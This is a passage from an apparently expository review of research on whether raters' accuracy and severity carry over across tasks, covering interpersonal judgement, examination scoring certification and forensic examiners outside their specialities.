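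The correlation between the jobs may be lower than the reported figure, which Borman (1979) describes as an estimate of the reliability of the pooled scores from both jobs. If that description is right, the Spearman–Brown formula puts the correlation at about 0.30, and the 65% becomes 60%. The choice of raters may also have raised the result. Borman started with 258 volunteers and invited the 150 whose answers to a set of personality, interest and ability measures were furthest from the group's average. Such people probably differ more in accuracy than an ordinary sample would. Measurement error lowers the result, since raters judged only eight performances per job. In any case, both tests used scripted conversations on video, the same kind of rating scale and the same procedure, which should help accuracy transfer.

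Borman also measured three rating errors. Halo is a tendency to give a person similar scores on every quality because of a general impression. Restriction of range here means a rater's habit of bunching scores in a narrow part of the scale. Both carried over reasonably well from one job to the other. The third error, leniency, was consistent within each job but not across them, so a student who was generous to recruiters was not reliably generous to managers. This does not fit easily with Crow and Hammond's explanation, in which leniency was one of the stable habits. However, two jobs are too few to show whether examiners' severity is consistent across tasks in general.

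A much smaller recent study, *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), suggests that another response habit, how often people choose "neutral", is stable across tasks. It covers ten people who gave preference judgements on two tasks, one about helpfulness and the other about harmlessness. Their rates of choosing "neutral" correlated at 0.73 across the tasks, though with so few people the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. How well a language model could imitate each person's judgements correlated at only 0.18, but this doesn't measure how accurate the judgements were.

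### Spotting a good judge without a test

Borman tested whether good judges can be recognised by their other qualities, comparing the students' accuracy with 16 summary measures of personality, interests, ability and background. Together these measures correlated at 0.52 with accuracy on the two jobs combined. A combination of 16 measures will fit some of the chance variation in any sample, and a standard adjustment for this lowered the correlation to 0.41. Squaring 0.41 gives the 17% of the variance in accuracy that Borman attributed to individual traits. The adjusted correlation was 0.28 for the recruiter job alone and 0.33 for the manager job alone, equivalent to about 8% and 11% of the variance.

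The accurate raters tended to be intelligent and attentive to detail, with high grades and little self-doubt. Borman considered this profile tentative because the individual correlations were small, though most were similar for both jobs. They also resembled the findings of older studies, which he took as some support for the idea that a few qualities help raters in many settings.

People's own accounts of their social skill are less useful. In *FriendBench* (2026), 280 people read, heard or watched conversations and judged how well the speakers knew each other. Their scores on a questionnaire about how well they process social information were highly reliable, but were related to accuracy only among those who read transcripts, whose judgements were no better than chance. Each person judged about 32 pairs, so luck alone would give their accuracies a standard deviation of about 9 percentage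 points. The researchers therefore warn against treating individual accuracy scores as a stable ranking by skill.

### The correlation across 135 tests

Borman's study covered only two jobs. By the 2010s psychologists had built many tests of "interpersonal accuracy", in which people judge others' emotions, personality, intentions or truthfulness. Schlegel, Boone and Hall (2017), in *Individual Differences in Interpersonal Accuracy*, collected 622 correlations between pairs of these tests, from 135 tests and 13,683 people in 103 samples. The overall correlation was 0.19, after adjusting for the many correlations that came from the same people. Correlations were generally higher between tests that covered similar domains and used similar methods.

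Many of the tests were unreliable, which must account for part of the low figure. *Validation of a performance measure of broad interpersonal accuracy* (Dael, Schlegel and colleagues, 2022) gives an average reported reliability of only 0.48. This is Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how well a test would correlate with another set of similar questions. Dividing 0.19 by 0.48 to correct for unreliability gives about 0.40. The correction is rough because some tests had no published reliability and may have been less reliable than the rest. The table below therefore also includes results for other values. It treats the tests as a random sample, as in the model of an evaluator effect and an evaluator-by-task effect.

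| Assumed reliability | Corrected correlation | Variance shared by all tests | Variance specific to one test | Measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.54 | 19% | 16% | 65% |
| 0.48 | 0.40 | 19% | 29% | 52% |
| 0.70 | 0.27 | 19% | 51% | 30% |

In the middle row, measurement error cuts the correlation by more than half, but even perfect tests would correlate at only 0.40. A single skill could explain all the stable differences between people only if the average reliability were about 0.19, far below the reported figure. Measurement error is therefore a good reason to think that the general component is larger than the observed correlation of 0.19, but not that judging people is one ability. The 0.40 also doesn't apply to every pair of tests. The correlation is presumably higher between two tests of recognising emotions from faces, and lower between a test of emotions and a test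 of lie detection.

Even within one domain, accuracy can be quite specific. Hall, Back and colleagues (2018), in *How do different ways of measuring individual differences in zero-acquaintance personality judgment*, combined five studies in which people judged strangers on the Big Five personality traits. Accuracy on one trait correlated very weakly with accuracy on the others, so someone who could tell which strangers were extraverted was hardly more likely than anyone else to know which were conscientious. Here too, error may have lowered the correlations, because each person's accuracy on a trait is itself a correlation across the strangers judged, and with 20 strangers its standard error is roughly 0.2.

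Hall and colleagues also compared two scores for the same judgements, one for how well a person compares strangers on a given trait and one for how well they describe a single stranger's profile of traits. The two scores were generally only weakly correlated, and the correlations became negligible once the researchers removed the overlap in the data. The same may be true of evaluators who mark written work. A teacher who can rank essays on clarity will not necessarily notice that one of them is clear but badly argued, so a test of the first ability could miss a weakness in the second.

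### Lie detection

Lie detection is an extreme case. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo concluded from a 2008 meta-analysis that people differ little in their ability to tell lies from truths, but do differ in how readily they believe what they hear.

Their earlier meta-analysis, *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), indicates that people have little ability to detect lies, which leaves little room for individuals to differ. On average, people were right 54% of the time, correctly classifying 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. If accepting a true statement counts as a hit and accepting a lie as a false alarm, these rates give a d′ of 0.20, which is very poor discrimination, and a c of −0.18, which is a lean towards belief.

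The same meta-analysis reports an effect of about 0.40 for average accuracy measured against the differences between judges. If this means that the 4-point lead over guessing is 0.40 of a standard deviation, then judges' scores have a standard deviation of about 10 points. That much spread need not reflect differences in ability, because on a test of 25 statements, luck alone would produce it among equally able judges.

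A difference in trust can look like a difference in skill, as with the strict and lenient evaluators in the first section, and the effect is larger when people are poor at telling true statements from false ones. If 80% of the statements were true, a trusting person (c = −0.5) with a d′ of 0.20 would be right 65% of the time, while a suspicious person (c = 0.5) with the same d′ would be right only 42% of the time.

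Some researchers maintain that a few exceptional lie detectors exist. In *Deception Detection Expertise*, Gary Bond (2008) showed students and law-enforcement staff videotaped statements by paroled felons. He assessed candidates twice, using four tests, and identified two experts, both correctional officers, who scored over 80% in the first assessment. Retesting is essential because about one guesser in 170 will get at least 16 out of 20 right, so the top scorer in a large group will often just be lucky. Two real experts would be compatible with the meta-analysis, since a handful of unusual people hardly affects the spread in a population. Their success would not show how well they could judge other kinds of liar.

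### The case for a small general component

Several psychologists reply that a modest correlation should not be dismissed. *Is there a general skill in perceiving others accurately?* (2016), a chapter in a book edited by Hall, Schmid Mast and West, reports a modest but statistically significant overall relationship between tests. Schlegel and colleagues' correlation of 0.19 comes from more than 13,000 people, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Better tests might also reveal more of a shared ability. Dael and colleagues built one from short, wordless video clips of people at work, with questions about their intentions, personality, status and feelings. Despite this range, a single dimension was enough to describe the results.

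This result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of a general skill than it seems. The developers set out to make a one-dimensional test, and over successive studies they kept the items that met their selection criteria and dropped or changed others, which tends to remove whatever is specific to one kind of judgement. The clips also came from the same 30 actors and used only nonverbal cues, so part of the common dimension could be skill with that material. A stronger test of generality would compare performance across unrelated materials and formats, as the 2017 meta-analysis did.

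The general component may also include something other than insight into people. Intelligence probably contributes, since Borman's accurate raters tended to be intelligent and Dael and colleagues expected a small correlation with intelligence from earlier research. Having typical opinions could also help wherever the "right" answer is an average of other people's judgements. In *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026), 129 students in Japan and China rated artworks, fashion and landscapes. Students whose taste was closer to the group's in one domain tended to be slightly closer in the others, with correlations between 0.19 and 0.29. If researchers had treated the group's average as the correct answer, the students would have appeared to have a small general skill, even though nobody can be correct about beauty in the way they can be about a lie.

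If the whole 0.19 correlation does reflect real skill, however, someone who scores one standard deviation above average on one test should score about a fifth of a standard deviation above average on another. The better of two people on the first test would have a 56% chance of being better on the second. An organisation that chose the top tenth of scorers would get people who averaged a third of a standard deviation above the mean on the new task. That gain is worth having if it costs nothing and the organisation chooses many people, but one test score is a poor basis for trusting a particular person on a different task.

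Averaging several tests predicts performance on a new test better than a single test does, but only up to a limit. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.19, the average of ten different tests would correlate at about 0.36 with an eleventh, and adding more tests could not raise this above 0.44. Two tests of the same kind of judgement, each with a reliability of 0.48, would correlate at 0.48. On these figures, one test of that reliability in the target domain predicts performance there better than any number of tests chosen at random from other domains.

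## Severity and certification in examination scoring

Examination boards test raters on the kind of paper they are about to mark, and keep testing them during marking. They seldom rely on a rater's record elsewhere. Research on these programmes therefore shows how well a known-answer test predicts later accuracy when the source and target domains are almost identical. It also shows whether a rater who is strict on one task, test or occasion is strict on the next.

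### How a scoring programme works

*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (Palermo, 2022) describes a programme that tested the English of about 1.7 million American schoolchildren in 2017. Applicants for rating jobs needed a four-year degree, references and a successful interview. Trainees studied a rubric, which describes what each score requires, and then sample answers that illustrated each score. They marked practice sets and received feedback. To qualify, they had to match the experts' scores on at least 70% of the responses in either of two sets of ten. Scores ran from 0 to 2, and an error of two points failed the set.

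During live scoring, 5% of the responses already had expert scores. Raters could not tell these from the rest, so they could not take special care over them. Two raters independently scored 15% of the responses, and supervisors used both checks to decide whose work to reread. The qualifying stage is called "certification" here because "calibration", the term testing organisations often use, could wrongly suggest that it concerns stated confidence.

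Ten responses make a very short test. A trainee whose long-run accuracy is 60% has a 38% chance of getting at least seven of ten right, and a 62% chance of doing so on at least one of two sets. For a trainee with 80% accuracy, the chance of passing at least one of two sets is 99%. The rule against two-point errors lowers all these chances somewhat. Few good raters fail a test like this, but many weak ones pass, which is one reason to keep checking raters after they qualify.

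### Certification and later accuracy

Ricker-Pedley (2011), in *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring*, tested whether raters' certification results predict their later accuracy. Forty-five raters scored a certification set of 75 responses to a retired essay prompt from the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), an admissions test for graduate study. They then scored another 100 responses to the same prompt. All the responses had established scores. Raters who were more accurate on the certification set tended to be more accurate on the later responses.

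Longer certification tests were more reliable and correlated more strongly with later accuracy, as expected, since they have less sampling error. Ricker-Pedley found that even tests of 10 responses correlated reasonably well with later accuracy and classified raters correctly 87% of the time.

The 87% is how often the short test gave the same result as the full 75-response test. It does not measure how well the short test predicted raters' later performance. It also depends on how many raters passed the full test. If 80% did, a short test that passed everyone would agree with it 80% of the time.

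Ricker-Pedley also examined a stricter rule, under which raters failed if they gave even one score far from the correct one. Results under this rule correlated better with later accuracy, but the rule made the short tests much worse at classifying raters. The probable reason is that large errors are rare, so passing a short test under this rule depends mostly on luck. A rater who makes a large error on 2% of papers has an 82% chance of getting through 10 responses without one, but only a 22% chance of getting through 75.

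Ricker-Pedley's result is good evidence for the narrowest kind of transfer, from one batch of essays to another with the same prompt and scoring standard. The correlation doesn't show how well the same raters would have scored essays on another prompt, let alone in another subject.

A later GRE study, *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019), covered a longer period but no wider range of tasks. Forty-six experienced raters each scored up to 630 essays. The influence of certification on the first day lasted through at least three days of scoring, so the researchers concluded that raters may not need to recertify daily. They also found signs that raters' accuracy depended on which of two prompt types they scored. But each rater scored only one type, so the study could not show whether raters who were accurate on one type would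 also be accurate on the other.

### Severity across criteria, tasks and tests

Certification does not remove differences in severity. Eckes (2005), in *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, analysed the marks of about 1,350 people who took the Test of German as a Foreign Language in April 2002. The raters were experienced teachers and specialists who had met strict selection criteria, and the programme trained and monitored them. Yet severity ranged over 4.26 logits among the 29 writing raters, about a third of the range in examinees' proficiency, and over 2.85 logits among the 31 speaking raters.

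Eckes then used the many-facet Rasch model to test whether each rater was equally severe across all examinees, writing criteria and speaking tasks. The table gives the share of combinations of a rater with an examinee, criterion or task in which severity differed notably from the rater's usual level. Chance alone would produce about 5%. The last column is the total number of ratings divided by the number of combinations.

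| Combination | Section | Number tested | Notable differences | Average ratings in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater and examinee | Writing | 2,568 | 3.6% | 3 |
| Rater and examinee | Speaking | 2,481 | 2.6% | 7 |
| Rater and task | Speaking | 279 | 15.4% | 58 |
| Rater and criterion | Writing | 87 | 37.9% | 94 |

As in Eckes's smaller set of essay data, raters were much less consistent across criteria and tasks than across examinees. The shifts across criteria and tasks are far too common to be chance, but the low figures for examinees are weak evidence that severity was steady across them, because a shift of half a logit is fairly easy to detect in 94 ratings and almost impossible to detect in three. Even if writing raters' severity had varied as much between examinees as it did between criteria, only about 6% of the rater–examinee combinations would have crossed the threshold.

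Eckes's summary statistics imply that, in the speaking test, raters' general severity had a standard deviation of about 0.8 logits, while their shifts in severity from task to task had a standard deviation of about 0.35. On those figures, raters' severity on two speaking tasks would correlate at a little over 0.8. Many raters shifted by a detectable amount, but a strict rater on one task was usually strict on the others too. The correlation may be lower when different people perform the tasks, because each rater here heard the same examinee do several tasks in a row, and an impression from one could have carried over to the next.

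This result is much better than Borman's, whose students were not consistently lenient across two jobs. The most likely explanation is that the speaking tasks had far more in common. They belonged to one examination, used one proficiency scale and had raters with the same training.

When raters have a list of acceptable answers, their severity seems to depend even less on the question. In Eckes (2020), *Rater-Mediated Listening Assessment*, nine raters and one expert marked 200 examinees' answers to 15 short questions about recordings. The raters differed in severity, though less than raters of writing or speaking typically do, and there was no sign that any rater's severity changed from question to question. Their accuracy, measured against the expert's marks, was high and did not detectably change with the question either. Few studies test whether accuracy is stable as well as severity,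 so this evidence is valuable, although it covers only nine people and one narrow kind of marking.

Severity carries over less well between whole tests. Coniam and Papargyris (2021), in *Examiner Quality and Consistency across LanguageCert Writing Tests*, studied up to 27 examiners who marked six English writing tests, from beginner (A1) to most advanced (C2). The examiners' severity correlated at 0.70 between the two most advanced tests, 0.53 between the two easiest, and 0.01 between A1 and B1, which are only two levels apart.

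Coniam and Papargyris's figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that an examiner who is strict at one level will quite likely be strict at others. The 15 correlations in strictness between pairs of tests average 0.38. Examiners marked only six scripts per test, and the study's standard errors imply a reliability of about 0.7. Correcting for this unreliability raises the average to roughly 0.5. With so few examiners, any single correlation is very uncertain, and the one between A1 and B1 could plausibly be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.4.

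The order of marking could also have affected the pattern. The examiners worked upwards from A1 over a day and a half, and after each test the chief examiner revealed his own scores and led a discussion. Neighbouring tests were therefore close in time as well as in difficulty. An examiner who learned that their A1 marks were too harsh might well have marked later tests more leniently, which would weaken the correlation between A1 and those tests.

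### Severity from year to year

A rater's severity and consistency may also change between administrations of the same examination. Lamprianou, Tsagari and Kyriakou (2020), in *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination*, used one measure of severity and two of consistency to follow a large group of raters who marked the writing paper of a national examination in English as a foreign language between 2002 and 2014. Individual raters' characteristics were not stable and were difficult, though not impossible, to predict from one administration to the next. Past data became less useful as the group's membership changed. The group's characteristics became more stable when it kept its members and less stable when many newcomers arrived.

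*Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (Palermo, Bunch and Ridge, 2019) measured raters' severity against expert scores over three consecutive administrations of a multi-state American testing programme, from 2016 to 2018. Scoring in mathematics was relatively stable. Raters became slightly more severe on short English answers, and on essays they became slightly more severe on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The cumulative drift changed students' results by less than one point on scales that ranged over 432 to 582 points, according to a summary from the researchers' company, Measurement Incorporated (*A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, 2019).

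The two findings are compatible because Lamprianou and colleagues asked whether individual raters' severity stays the same, whereas the multi-state study estimated the net effect on students' scores. If half of the raters become stricter and half more lenient by the same amount, the average does not change. A stable average is good news for a programme that spreads papers among hundreds of raters, but it does not justify assuming that any one rater is as severe as last year.

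Raters may also differ in how much their severity changes over time. *A Longitudinal Study of Judge Leniency* (Lunz, 1999) tracked 57 judges over 17 administrations of a practical histology examination and rated their severity on a scale from 0 for the most lenient judge to 100 for the most severe. Two judges who each graded 13 times averaged 64 and 27, and neither strayed more than 20 points from their average. Two others both averaged 43, but one was steady and the other erratic. One judge twice skipped four administrations and still stayed within a 10-point range, while two others drifted from fairly severe to fairly lenient. Lunz chose these cases as illustrations, so they do not show how common each pattern is.

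### When severity can be corrected

If a rater's severity is stable, a testing programme can correct for it. In Eckes's writing data, the most severe of the 29 raters and another who was slightly stricter than average gave one examinee's essay an average mark of 4.33, or level 4. Adjusting for the raters' severity raised the mark to 4.65, or level 5. Another examinee received 4.50, or level 5, from two very lenient raters, but adjustment lowered the mark to 4.03, or level 4. Adjusting everybody's marks would have changed the final level for 13.5% of examinees in writing and 17.1% in speaking.

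It is harder to apply a correction from one task or year to another. Suppose that raters' severity has the same variance, σ², on both occasions, that its average stays the same, and that the correlation between the occasions is r. Subtracting each rater's old severity from their new scores leaves an error with a variance of

2σ²(1 − r)

The full correction leaves less than the original σ² only if r is greater than 0.5. Below that, it adds more error than it removes. A partial correction, which subtracts only r times the old severity, leaves σ²(1 − r²), so it never increases error on average.

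| Correlation between occasions | Error variance left by full correction | Error variance left by partial correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.40σ² | 0.36σ² |
| 0.5 | 1.00σ² | 0.75σ² |
| 0.2 | 1.60σ² | 0.96σ² |

Either correction would remove most of the error variance at r = 0.8, the estimate for the German speaking tasks. At r = 0.5, the estimate for the six English writing tests, the full correction would remove none of it and the partial correction would remove a quarter. The partial correction also requires knowing r, which a programme can learn only by measuring the same raters on both occasions.

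A programme can instead estimate severity again at each administration, but it then needs something that has stayed fixed. O'Neill (1999), in *Adjusting for Rater Severity Over Time*, explains that examiners usually link two administrations through raters who took part in both. If only one or two of many such raters have changed position relative to the others, the analyst can treat them as new raters and use the rest as the link. With only four shared raters, however, A and C might appear more lenient relative to B and D than before. The scores would fit equally well whether A and C had become more lenient or B and D had become stricter. O'Neill suggests assuming that the raters with steadier histories have not changed, which is sensible but still a guess.

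Papers with established scores provide a fixed reference point for measuring a rater's severity. Programmes that reuse old questions can also have the new raters rescore papers from the earlier administration. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) examines this method. Neither method can correct the scores of a rater whose severity changes unpredictably from paper to paper, because no single adjustment will fit them all. Correcting for severity also doesn't improve a rater's ability to distinguish stronger papers from weaker ones.

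### What certification has been shown to predict

The argument for certification is that programmes using it produce accurate scores. In the American English programme, 1,329 raters gave 644,670 scores to responses that experts had already scored, and they were off by an average of 0.15 points, which implies an exact match about 86% of the time. Only 3% of the variation in error came from differences between raters, compared with 22% from differences between responses. Palermo suggests that training, certification and monitoring probably kept the raters similar. This is plausible, but the programme had no uncertified raters for comparison, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

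*A Comparison of Newly-Trained and Experienced Raters on a Standardized Writing Assessment* (Attali, 2016) found that 14 newly trained raters who had passed an accuracy threshold performed much like 16 experienced ones. This suggests that passing an accuracy test can substitute for years of experience, although the groups were too small to rule out a difference of half a standard deviation between them. Davis (2014) found that training improved raters' agreement with established scores. However, the experienced teachers in that study were already about as consistent as raters of language tests in actual use before they had any training or saw the rubric. A scoring programme's success may therefore depend partly on whom it recruits.

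Among raters who passed certification, qualifying results only weakly predicted accuracy in live scoring. In Palermo's analysis, a rater who had scored 20 percentage points higher than another while qualifying was less than 0.02 points more accurate in live scoring. Raters who had made a two-point error on one qualifying set and then passed the other were about 0.02 points less accurate than comparable colleagues. Experience, education level and being a current teacher made no detectable difference.

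Two features of the programme help explain the weak relationship. Palermo's variance estimates imply that a set of ten responses would measure differences among these raters with a reliability of only about 0.3. Certification also restricted the range of raters, because people who failed to qualify never scored live papers, and the data cannot show whether they would have done much worse. A pass is therefore some reason to think a rater is adequate, but a high pass is hardly any reason to prefer that rater to one who only just qualified.

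None of this shows that a certificate for one task is valid for another, and the programme did not assume that it was. Raters could score only the questions for which they had qualified, and their training used a separate rubric for each research question and for each combination of writing purpose and age group. Most raters qualified on several similar questions, so the records could be used to test whether accuracy transfers between them. But Palermo's model has no rater-by-question term, so any such effect is part of the 71% of variation that the model leaves unexplained. Estimating that term would show whether the raters who were most accurate on one question were also the most accurate on others.

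## Expert knowledge and the limits of the field where it was gained

Examination records show little about how a good rater would do on unfamiliar material. Psychologists who study expertise have tested this more directly, often by giving experts problems from just outside their field.

### Why expertise should be narrow

Much of an expert's skill consists of stored knowledge about one field. William Chase and Herbert Simon demonstrated this in 1973 by showing a chess master, a strong club player and a beginner a position for five seconds and asking them to rebuild it from memory. On positions from the middle of real games, the master replaced about 16 pieces, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces stood at random, all three replaced only three or four. The usual explanation is that masters remember familiar groups of pieces as single "chunks" (Robson, Tangen and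 Searston, 2021, *The effect of expertise, target usefulness and image structure on visual search*). A random board contains few such groups. Later research found that masters keep an advantage even on random boards, but it is tiny compared with their advantage on real positions.

Robson and colleagues found something similar with fingerprints. They asked 44 accredited fingerprint examiners and 44 novices, matched for age, gender and education, to find a small fragment within a larger print and to spot differences between two prints. The examiners did better with normal prints. When the researchers scrambled the rest of the print but left the target area intact, the two groups performed about equally well overall. The examiners were still better at finding the most informative fragments in scrambled prints, perhaps only because they were better at holding those fragments in mind while they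 searched.

Knowledge of the field also matters for problems with no single right answer. In 1983 James Voss and colleagues asked people to imagine that they ran the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture and had to raise crop yields after several poor years. Specialists in Soviet politics first worked out why yields were low, then backed their proposals with detailed arguments. Chemists, who were experienced scientists, answered much as undergraduates did and spent little time on causes. Political scientists with other specialities came in between. The groups were small, but the pattern suggests that training helps a little in a neighbouring field and hardly at all in a distant one.

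### Case specificity in medicine

Doctors can be inconsistent even within their own profession. In *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka reported that a doctor's success with one simulated patient poorly predicted success with the next. Doctors whom colleagues had nominated as excellent diagnosticians were hard to tell apart from the rest. Later studies often found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 between doctors' performance on one case and on another. Researchers call this case specificity. They usually explained it by saying that diagnosis depends more on knowledge of the particular disease than on general reasoning skill.

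Geoffrey Norman and colleagues challenged that explanation in *How Specific Is Case Specificity?* (2006). If performance depends on knowing about a disease, a candidate who answers one question about a case well should also answer the others well. But in data from a Canadian licensing examination, candidates were very inconsistent from question to question within the same case, and this inconsistency contributed more error than the differences between cases. Kevin Eva had argued in 2003 that similar inconsistency occurs in many other areas of psychology, so gaps in medical knowledge are unlikely to explain all of it.

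On this view, much of case specificity is measurement noise. Suppose that scores on two cases correlate at 0.2 and that each score has a reliability of 0.4. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation to 0.5, which is far less discouraging for transfer between cases. But candidates answer each question only once, so nobody can separate bad luck from a narrow gap in knowledge, such as knowing how to diagnose a condition but not which drug to prescribe for it. Norman's result is good evidence that the case is the wrong unit for measuring specificity, but much weaker evidence that clinical ability is general.

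The chess players, political scientists and doctors were recalling material or solving problems, not checking another person's answer, so these studies are only indirect evidence about evaluators. They could understate how much less reliable reviewers become outside their field, because an outsider has few ways to spot a wrong answer that is fluent and consistent.

### Changing the material but not the judgement

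Forensic comparison is closer to evaluation. An examiner compares two images of fingerprints, cartridge cases or faces and decides whether both came from the same finger, gun or person. Examiners do not grade work, but they do give a verdict on the material in front of them, and researchers can test them on pairs whose source is known. They make the same kind of judgement whatever the material, so a fall in accuracy between fingerprints and faces is hard to attribute to a new scale or a new kind of answer.

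Fingerprint examiners cope well with the opposite change, where the material is the same but the task is new. The Psychonomic Society's *When 5 fingers make a person* describes an experiment in which examiners had to match prints to people, although their work only involves matching them to single fingers. The examiners typically expected to do badly, and they were less confident than the novices but more accurate.

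Fingerprint examiners' skill transferred less well to new material. *Expertise with unfamiliar objects is flexible to changes in task* (Searston and Tangen, 2017) compared examiners with undergraduates on fingerprints and on upside-down faces, which differ from person to person as prints do but are unfamiliar to almost everybody. Each of the two experiments had 16 examiners and 16 undergraduates. In the first, participants looked for the odd one out among 40 images. The examiners found 92% of the odd fingerprints and the undergraduates found 32%. With faces, the figures were 74% and 61%, and the examiners took nearly twice as long. In the second experiment, participants saw each pair of images for 400 milliseconds and judged whether they matched. The examiners did better than the undergraduates with prints but practically the same with faces.

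Searston and Tangen concluded that fingerprint expertise does not extend to a new class of images. Their second experiment supports this conclusion better than their first, in which the examiners did better than the comparison group with faces by 0.7 standard deviations, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A study with 16 people in each group has only about an even chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

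### A shared ability among novices

People without forensic training also differ in how well they compare images. Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022), in *Match me if you can*, tested whether the same people do well with different materials. They had 248 novices, 124 in each of two studies, compare faces, fingerprints, cartridge cases and artificial prints stamped with carved potatoes. They scored each task with d′, so a habit of favoring "same" or "different" should not have produced the results. Scores on every pair of tasks correlated positively and significantly.

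The researchers also used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation. In the first study, one component explained 42% of the variance in five measures, which were the four comparison tasks and a motivation questionnaire. All four tasks contributed to this component, but motivation did not. In the second study, the corresponding component explained 35% of the variance in six measures, including a visual search task and a test of learning visual patterns.

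These percentages can make the tasks seem more closely related than they are. Even if five measures were unrelated, the first component would explain 20% of their variance, because each measure contributes variance of its own. The published component loadings imply that the comparison tasks correlated at about 0.35 on average in the first study and 0.33 in the second. The lowest correlation was about 0.18, between faces and fingerprints in the first study. The highest, a little over 0.5 in both studies, was between fingerprints and artificial prints, which look the most alike.

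The tasks' reliabilities ranged from 0.61 to 0.92, and correcting for this unreliability raises the average correlation to about 0.45 in each study. That is only slightly higher than the rough corrected figure of 0.40 for tests of judging people in the 2017 meta-analysis, even though the novices here made the same kind of judgement in every task. Skill at comparing images seems to be partly general and partly specific to the kind of image.

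Careless participants could have produced some of the correlation, since someone who clicks at random will do badly on every task. But motivation was unrelated to performance, and the pattern-learning test, which carelessness should also have affected, was at most weakly related to the comparison tasks. Neither study measured intelligence, which could be part of the general component. In *Domain-general individual differences in visual comparison*, Growns, Gough and Helm (2024) later added footwear marks and toolmarks. They found that the ability extended across all five materials and was stable when they retested people.

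### Examiners outside their own field

Professional training could weaken this general ability, or at least make it matter less than specialised knowledge. Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2024), in *Jack of all trades, master of one*, tested 13 face examiners, 42 fingerprint examiners, 30 firearms examiners and 93 novices. Each person compared 40 pairs from each of four materials, and half of the pairs were matches. The fourth material was novel objects, prints from stamping tools, which were outside every group's speciality. The table gives the average d′ for each group. The last column divides the lead that examiners from other specialities had over novices by the lead that specialists in the material had.

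| Material | Examiners in that field | Examiners from other fields | Novices | Share of lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 2.19 | 1.91 | 1.65 | 48% |
| Fingerprints | 2.91 | 1.60 | 0.38 | 48% |
| Cartridge cases | 3.39 | 3.16 | 2.31 | 79% |
| Novel objects | – | 2.29 | 1.41 | – |

Examiners did best in their own field and still beat novices in the others. With fingerprints, the fingerprint examiners' average score is equivalent to being right about 93% of the time for an evaluator who favours neither verdict, compared with 79% for the other examiners and 58% for novices. Measured in d′, the outside examiners kept about half of the specialists' lead over novices with faces and fingerprints. They kept 79% of it with cartridge cases, but that share may be too high because the firearms examiners' d′ of 3.39, equivalent to about two mistakes in 40 comparisons, left them little room to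 score higher.

Skill transferred better between some fields than others. Face examiners averaged 2.20 on fingerprints, while firearms examiners averaged 1.34. With only 13 face examiners, the gap could partly reflect who volunteered, but it is a reason not to expect performance to drop equally whenever examiners work outside their field.

Research on expertise would predict less transfer than this. Growns and colleagues cite a study in which experts on modern cars were better than novices at telling modern cars apart, but not antique cars. The result also seems to conflict with Searston and Tangen's, since the fingerprint examiners here did beat novices at comparing faces (1.95 against 1.65). That may be because the faces were upright this time and the samples were larger. Viewing time may matter too. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023)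 cite earlier results in which face examiners did no better than students when they saw each pair of faces for two seconds, but did better with 30 seconds. If examiners in other disciplines also rely on comparing features slowly, one by one, a 400-millisecond display would remove most of their advantage.

It is unclear whether examiners learned the skill they carried into other fields or already had it when they were hired, because nobody randomly assigned people to become examiners. Robson and colleagues found no relationship between examiners' years of experience and how well they found fragments, which is weak evidence against the idea that practice keeps improving a general skill. However, most of the benefit of training could come early.

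Towler and colleagues show that natural talent can produce the same kind of transfer. They tested seven "super-recognisers", people who are exceptionally good with faces without special training. On average, they outperformed ordinary people by 2.97 standard deviations on tests with human faces and by 0.88 on tests with other material, including fingerprints and the faces of other primates. In the novice studies, scores with faces correlated with scores on the other materials at an average of 0.27 and 0.29, so the second lead, at 30% of the first, is about what one would expect after selecting people for extreme scores with faces. Seven people are too few to establish the figure, but a profession that recruits people with a talent for comparison should outperform novices on related tasks even if its training is completely specific to its own task.

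The choice of novices could also have widened the gap. Growns and colleagues recruited them through an online research platform, while the examiners were unpaid volunteers from forensic organisations. But the examiners reported lower motivation than the novices, and their small lead on a test of learning visual patterns was not statistically significant.

### Why home scores did not predict scores elsewhere

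Growns and colleagues then asked whether the examiners who did best in their own fields also did best outside them. They scored each examiner's d′ relative to the novices' average and spread, and combined the results for the two unfamiliar forensic materials into one score. The intervals below are approximate and assume that the 85 examiners form a single sample.

| Scores compared | Correlation | 95% interval | p value |
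|---|---|---|---|
| Home field and other fields | −0.09 | −0.30 to 0.13 | 0.389 |
| Home field and novel objects | 0.20 | −0.01 to 0.40 | 0.064 |
| Other fields and novel objects | 0.30 | 0.09 to 0.48 | 0.005 |

Examiners' scores in their own speciality did not predict their scores in other fields. In the abstract, the researchers describe performance in the speciality as associated with performance on novel objects, but that correlation was not statistically significant. Its Bayes factor was 1.25, which means the data were barely more likely if a correlation existed than if it did not. The two scores from outside the examiners' speciality were clearly related to each other.

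The small sample cannot explain the first result on its own. If examiners varied as novices do, the correlation between one material and the average of two others would be about 0.4, well outside the interval. Growns and colleagues suggest restriction of range as an explanation, because training may bring everyone in a field to a similar level. Face and firearms examiners did vary much less than novices on their own material (standard deviations of 0.37 against 0.67 for faces, and 0.48 against 0.94 for firearms). But fingerprint examiners, who made up half the sample, varied as much as novices did (0.61 against 0.62).

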